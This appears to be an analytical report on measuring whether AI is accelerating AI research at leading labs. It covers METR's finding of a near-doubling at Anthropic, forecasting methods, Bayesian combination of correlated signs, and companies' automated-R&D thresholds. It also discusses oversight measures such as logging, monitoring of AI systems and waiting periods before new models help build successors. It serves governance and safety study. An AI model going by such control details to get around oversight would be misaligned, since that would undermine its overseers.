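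The third method used revenue, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Revenue figures have the advantage of coming from real accounts, but the forecaster still has to guess how much a company would be earning when it automated coding. Revenue also depends on both capabilities and business decisions, such as how much compute to sell and at what margin.

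Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he chose the inputs to all three himself, and the group admits that its members may have favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

Less than three months later, the forecasts changed abruptly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%. On this measure, the world was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, though it had trailed the scenario on most other measures for more than a year.

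The group now forecasts a different milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher". A company with this AI would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Several methods give similar dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
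| Extending the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's ratings of how far it has automated R&D | late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of uplift | mid-2028 |

At least three of these five methods depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement doesn't amount to five separate confirmations. The full model gives a later date if AI's effect was only 1.2-fold in May, since many of the runs that reach 1.7 by November are growing differently. The analysis was published quickly and comes with a warning that the modelling may contain errors.

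Other forecasters moved less. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and complains that people should have revised their forecasts months earlier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought METR's report was "missing too much" to be convincing. It also describes how small this community is. Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member whose forecasts turned sharply more alarming in November, and the AI Futures Project works one floor above METR. People who share offices, friends and sources may all be right, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers.

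### What moved between October 2025 and November 2026

METR dates Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025 and published its finding on 5 November 2026. In the 13 months between, several other signs moved.

| When | Sign | What a careful reader could have concluded |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 has twice the time horizon of a model released two months earlier | Perhaps a faster pace, but the interval is enormous |
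| February | Developers refuse to do without AI in METR's second trial | AI had become more useful, by an unknown amount |
| February, inside government | British testers shorten their estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks | A faster pace in one narrow field |
| April | Mythos Preview scores 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend, and Opus 4.7 lands close to it | A jump, not yet a new slope |
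| May | METR's chart reaches its 16-hour limit | The best public measure can no longer show an acceleration |
| June | Anthropic reports eight times as much merged code per engineer | Real uplift, much smaller than eightfold |
| August | Reports of security flaws surge while algorithm records stay flat | AI was changing some research, but not visibly AI R&D |
| August | Anthropic says its research is probably not yet twice as fast | A significant speed-up, on the company's word |
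| September to early November | Anthropic estimates at least 1.5-fold, then about 1.7-fold | Probably a real acceleration, still on the company's word |

The British estimate comes from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised this to every 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth a year instead of nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI's estimate was the best early sign from outside the companies, but the faster figure covers the whole period since late 2024, so it doesn't point to October 2025 in particular.

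No public evidence would have justified confidence in a doubling before the autumn. The earliest signs were ambiguous, and the clearest public chart stopped working in May, when it was most needed. The last two rows contain the first direct estimates of acceleration, and thezvi dates the 1.5-fold figure to about six weeks before METR's report. Revenue growth had also risen, but the changing mix of companies explains much of that. OpenAI's capabilities index and American productivity barely moved.

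The delay may be shorter than it looks, because AI's share of the acceleration probably grew during the year. If AI alone produced only about a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, as in one of the AI Futures Project's calculations, then the figures published in June and August came fairly soon after AI's effect became significant.

Specialists were partly looking for the wrong sign. In February, Anthropic based its case for low risk on whether its model could replace a junior researcher. METR (2026) objected in May that this overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation, and its later findings roughly matched that concern. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside its November report, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July, almost four months earlier, had already crossed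 the company's early-warning line.

One year is a poor test because it includes only one event, and it is easy to pick out the indicators that moved. A fair test would also count false alarms. In 2024, the time horizon and Epoch AI's index both began to rise faster, for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. Anyone who had treated either change as a warning of a feedback loop would have raised the alarm more than a year too early.

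### Combining signs

An invented example shows how much evidence a few imperfect signs can provide together. Suppose AI has begun to speed up progress at 100 of 1,000 AI companies, so the starting probability for any one company is 10%. A certain sign appears at 80% of those 100 companies and at 20% of the other 900.

The sign therefore appears in 80 companies where the acceleration is real and in 180 where it isn't, so the probability that a company showing the sign is really accelerating is 80 / 260, or 31%. Across all the companies, the sign is right far more often than it is wrong, but most of the companies that show it are false alarms because real acceleration is rare.

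Suppose a second sign appears, equally reliable and independent of the first. It shows up in 64 of the 80 and 36 of the 180, so the probability rises to 64 / (64 + 36), or 64%. A third such sign would raise it to 88%.

This calculation only works if the signs are independent, and two signs from the same company rarely are. Suppose a company gives all its staff powerful coding agents, and they merge more code and report higher uplift. Both can happen even if most of the new code is useless and the company's models improve no faster. The same managers also decide which figures to publish, and they may prefer those that support the same conclusion. So if the first sign is a false alarm, the second is likely to be one too.

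Suppose the second sign appears in 80% of the false alarms instead of 20%, and in 90% of the real cases. It then appears in 72 companies with a real acceleration and 144 without one, so the probability of a real acceleration is 72 / 216, or 33%. The second sign has raised that probability by only two percentage points, from 31%, while an independent sign would have raised it to 67%.

Anthropic's merged code, staff polls, automation ratings and index scores are closer to this second case. METR's access helps because METR could check the records and had no reason to favour a dramatic answer, but the records still came from one company. Even signs from different places can share a cause. For example, Mythos Preview raised the British cyber results and probably also helped find many of the flaws in the public databases.

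The absence of a sign is also evidence, and it matters more when the sign was likely to have appeared by now in a real case. Suppose national productivity would already have jumped in 5% of real cases and 2% of the others. If it hasn't jumped, a probability of 64% falls only to 63%. Whether a second AI company has also sped up is much more informative. If that would have happened in 60% of real cases and 20% of the others, then finding the company still on its old trend lowers the probability from 64% to 47%.

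## How to set a threshold and verify that it has been crossed

A forecaster can wait for more evidence, but a company about to train its next model has to decide whether to act on the current estimate. It helps to agree on a threshold beforehand, because people who want to go ahead can usually find a reason why the latest evidence falls short. A usable threshold specifies what to measure, which baseline to compare it with, how strong the evidence must be, who decides whether the threshold has been crossed, and what happens if it has.

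### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July, Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI R&D as met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

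1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as the baseline.
2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or higher general productivity.
3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

In Anthropic's example of a doubling in the pace of progress, training compute and algorithmic efficiency might each triple in a baseline year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace fits two such years into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9). If compute still only triples, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Anthropic also warns that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity. If labour and experiment compute are equally important to research, and better algorithms supply half of all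 progress, then doubling researchers' speed would make capabilities improve only about 1.2 times as fast.

The baseline is the weakest part of the definition. Progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as its fastest "extended" progress before AI contributed much. The second comparison prevents an unusually slow period from making ordinary progress look like an acceleration. But "extended" means at least three generations of models, and a rate estimated from three models is imprecise. If three models come out four months apart and their scores scatter by about 3 points, as in the earlier worked example, the slope through them has a typical error of 6.4 points a year, compared with 1.7 for seven models over two years. Anthropic's long-run rate was about 13.6 points a year, so the fastest of several three-model stretches could easily reach 20 by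 luck. Progress would then have to reach 40 points a year to count as a doubling, while METR's estimate of the current rate is about 26. Anthropic could avoid this problem by publishing its baseline as a number.

The three conditions require different evidence. AI's role only has to be plausible, and METR's estimate that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration easily meets that standard. The third condition is harder to meet. METR sees a significant risk of further acceleration but doesn't predict it, so a reader could accept METR's doubling and still doubt that Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

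### Three months from "not met" to "met"

Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, covers models up to 15 July. The company still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but was noticeably less confident because its best tests no longer distinguished between models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

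Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

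No measurement of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate from Anthropic's index was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with the spread implied by the interval's upper end, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. If the threshold is "twice as fast", the company therefore also needs to specify how likely a doubling must be before it acts.

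Anthropic's position then changed quickly, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) shows by comparing the documents for the company's stock-market listing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that it had already missed one in this way and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic set the price range for its share sale in the same filing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

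One day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged in its system card, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The card covers one model, while the filing covers where the company expects its research to go. The rate of progress is also measured across a series of models, so it makes limited sense to ask whether a single model has doubled it.

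Thezvi reports that Cotra, who was not one of METR's investigators, read their report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. Her view does not necessarily conflict with most researchers' view of the July models, because METR's doubling is for October.

There are good reasons to let a company act on its expectations. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, and by the time a faster trend shows up in test scores, the research that caused it is already finished. But outsiders have a much harder time checking an expectation than a measurement. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them.

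The missing numbers may come from the analysis that McCandlish promised on 5 November. According to the statement in ETV Bharat, it was due in the coming weeks and would cover where Anthropic stood against its own policy. A week later, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The analysis would be most useful if it included a forecast that could be proved wrong. Doubling the old rate of 13.6 points a year would mean about 27 points over the next twelve months. If Anthropic considers its forecasts too sensitive to publish now, it could give them to METR under seal and release them a year later.

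### What Anthropic then had to do

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training. An earlier version of its policy did include a pledge to pause if capabilities far outstripped safety research, but Semafor reports that the company dropped it, partly because executives saw little point in stopping alone while competitors raced ahead. The present policy lists things that Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do:

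- carry out ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour, by staff or by AI systems;
- examine its models systematically for dangerous goals, partly by studying their internal workings;
- get better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programme combined;
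- publish its progress on all of this, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

Anthropic has a separate, much more demanding list of what it thinks every leading company should do at this point. For example, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even its own chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following this second list unilaterally.

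Opinions differ on how much such a policy is worth. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* favors honesty about constraints over promises that a company won't keep, but warns that other developers could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that a policy built around flexibility asks the public to trust the company. This objection has some force, because Anthropic revised the policy four times between 24 February and 8 July, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the AI R&D threshold among the parts that had changed since the previous report. Some revisions are improvements. For example, the July threshold clearly covers acceleration before full automation, which METR had said the February analysis overlooked. But a company that can change its threshold should at least judge each model by the version in force when that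 model finished training.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*). Anthropic will also keep each new advanced model from working on later models for its first 14 days. More than 100 further employees are moving to safety and security projects (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Amodei described the delay as proactive and said no incident had prompted it.

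The 14-day wait is a new kind of safeguard because it acts on the feedback loop, but its direct effect on speed is small. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. If a new model makes research 20% faster, they lose about three days' worth of progress in 14 days. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, they would lose 12 to 18. The longer wait would also leave time for someone to check the model. METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted 78 days, so no comparable review could finish within two weeks.

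### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading developers have thresholds for the same danger, but set them differently. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Companies revise these documents often, so anyone applying a threshold should check for a newer version.

| Company | How much faster | Compared with | Or, alternatively |
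|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 times | Its fastest sustained progress without much help from AI | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers |
| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | 5 times, for several months | Progress in 2024 | A superhuman AI research scientist |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" | Historical rates | AI could replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost |

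A company whose rate of progress had doubled because of AI would therefore have crossed Anthropic's threshold but be well short of OpenAI's. Whether it had crossed Google DeepMind's would depend on what "substantially" means. In the simple feedback model, a doubling corresponds to a loop strength of 0.5 and a fivefold pace to 0.8, where 1 is self-sustaining. OpenAI's Critical level is much closer to self-sustaining, which may be why the consequence is harsher. Under the April 2025 text, OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

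OpenAI also has a lower level, "High", which a model reaches when, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This is a sensible early stage, but deciding whether a model has reached it requires judging how useful the model is, which has all the problems of measuring uplift.

Google DeepMind lists both of its levels as not reached for Gemini 4 Argon, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. This is weak evidence that Google is progressing more slowly than Anthropic, because the two companies use different definitions and outsiders have not examined Google's internal records the way METR examined Anthropic's.

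### Who can check

Anthropic holds nearly all the evidence about its own threshold and has not released its best models. METR had far better access than the public, but it neither asked for nor received the unreleased models themselves, and it relied on scores that Anthropic's staff had produced. There is no sign that anyone altered the scores, but an auditor would normally rerun a random sample of the tests, and future evaluators should do the same.

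The terms of access have improved a little. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate review done in October, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything, though it made no redactions. In November, METR had the right to disclose when redactions affected its findings. It also had much more data, but in exchange it could tell the public less of what it saw.

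McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. Brinsa replies that when a model is helping to build its successor, oversight could make a difference only in the period between an advance and its disclosure. On this view, if a redacted report comes out after the fact, the public learns its verdict too late to use it. thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version.

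McCandlish's argument is convincing for research methods but much less so for measurements. A new training technique could save a rival months of work. A rival that learned Anthropic's efficiency had grown, say, fivefold in a year would know that something worked, but not how to do it. Even methods lose their value as rivals catch up, so Anthropic could release most of the redacted evidence after a year without helping rivals much. That would be too late for decisions about the present models, but it would let outsiders find out whether METR's judgement deserved their trust.

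### Proposals for disclosure

The easiest improvement would be for companies to publish their internal scores every quarter. They would give the index score of every large model, including unreleased ones, and the date when most employees could first use that model. METR used that date to put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Publishing the scores would show an acceleration months before the models went on sale, without disclosing the companies' methods. The main danger is that companies would choose flattering tests, so an outsider should pick the tests and keep some of them secret.

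**A shared standard based on pretraining loss.** OpenAI's publication of its loss record makes a shared standard possible in principle, but companies would first need a common unit, such as loss per byte of text. Suppose one company's model has a loss of 0.76 per token and its tokens average 4 bytes, while another's has a loss of 0.90 per token and its tokens average 5 bytes. The second model is slightly better despite its higher loss per token, because its loss per byte is 0.18 and the first model's is 0.19. An independent body could hold a secret collection of recent text and have each company run its models on it in a secure environment. All the companies would then take the same test, which would be much harder to train for than a public benchmark.

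Pretraining loss would make a poor threshold on its own. OpenAI's loss barely moved during the acceleration of 2024, when progress came from reinforcement learning. A legal limit on loss would push companies further toward reinforcement learning, since they could keep their base models just within the limit and put the extra effort into later training. Pretraining loss would work better as one of several required figures.

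At present, a company can stop publishing a figure on AI self-improvement as soon as it becomes embarrassing. A law could require companies to report a fixed list of indicators, with set definitions and dates. GovAI's researchers have proposed suitable metrics, and in October METR published its own proposal for what the public needs to know about the acceleration of AI R&D. AI research changes faster than regulations do, so a regulator would need the power to replace indicators quickly. For example, merged code per engineer looked informative two years ago but would be uninformative once agents write and merge everything.

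**Confidential reports to government** largely answer McCandlish's objection, since a government agency does not train competing models. They would also let one agency compare all the companies, which no company can do itself. But the agency would need staff who can interpret the data and the authority to act on it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Confidential reports to a government that does not intend to act could make things worse by giving the public the false impression that the government is in control.

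Outside evaluators can examine the evidence for a reported figure and ask why it changed, which is impossible with a reporting form alone. Amodei has proposed a law that would give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's and let regulators block training or internal use when the risk is unacceptable. This would fix the biggest weakness of the present arrangement, which is that a company can decline to invite an evaluator back, so METR depends on the companies' goodwill to do its work.

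There are also very few evaluators. Repeating METR's 11-week assessment every quarter at three companies, with four researchers at each, would keep twelve people busy for most of the year, and the AI companies would like to hire those same people.

The best arrangement is probably to publish scores every quarter, give the sensitive details to government, and let evaluators check a sample of both. Anyone could see from the published scores when to start asking questions, and the evaluators could answer them.

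### How early to raise the alarm

With the numbers in the earlier worked example, a doubling in the pace of progress takes about eight months to stand out in an index. A company that waited for that evidence before raising the alarm would by then have made sixteen months' worth of progress at its old pace, but done only eight months of safety work.

False alarms also do harm. Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a careful company pauses because of a false alarm, a less careful one may take the lead. Each false alarm also makes the next alarm easier to ignore. A threshold based only on the pace of progress would have come close to triggering a false alarm in 2024, when reasoning models sped up progress. Anthropic's condition about the cause of the speedup is meant to prevent this, but it also delays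 the alarm, because the cause takes longer to establish than the pace.

The two costs can be weighed against each other. Let p be the probability that the acceleration is real, F the cost of acting on a false alarm and L the cost of failing to act on a real one. Acting is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

p > F / (F + L)

If a missed warning would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, a company should act at any probability above 10%. Anthropic's index suggests a probability of 40%. At that level, the company should act unless a false alarm would do more than two thirds as much harm as a missed warning.

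F depends heavily on the action. Logging what AI agents do is useful even if progress has not accelerated, so it is worth doing at a very low probability. Inviting an evaluator takes some staff time. Delaying a training run is far more disruptive, and stopping could lose a company its position. A single threshold for every action will therefore trigger the minor ones too late or the drastic ones too early. Anthropic notes in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder consequences, may be sensible. It could, for instance, start monthly reports to government at a 10% chance of a doubling, lengthen the wait before new models help to build their successors at 40%, and postpone the next training run at 80%.

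Companies also need a rule for ending an alarm. Anthropic's determination depends on models that do not exist yet, and those models may improve less than expected. Without a rule, the company would have to stay on alert indefinitely or quietly drop the determination when it became inconvenient. It could commit to withdrawing the determination if its next four frontier models improve at less than 1.5 times the old rate, and to publishing the scores either way.
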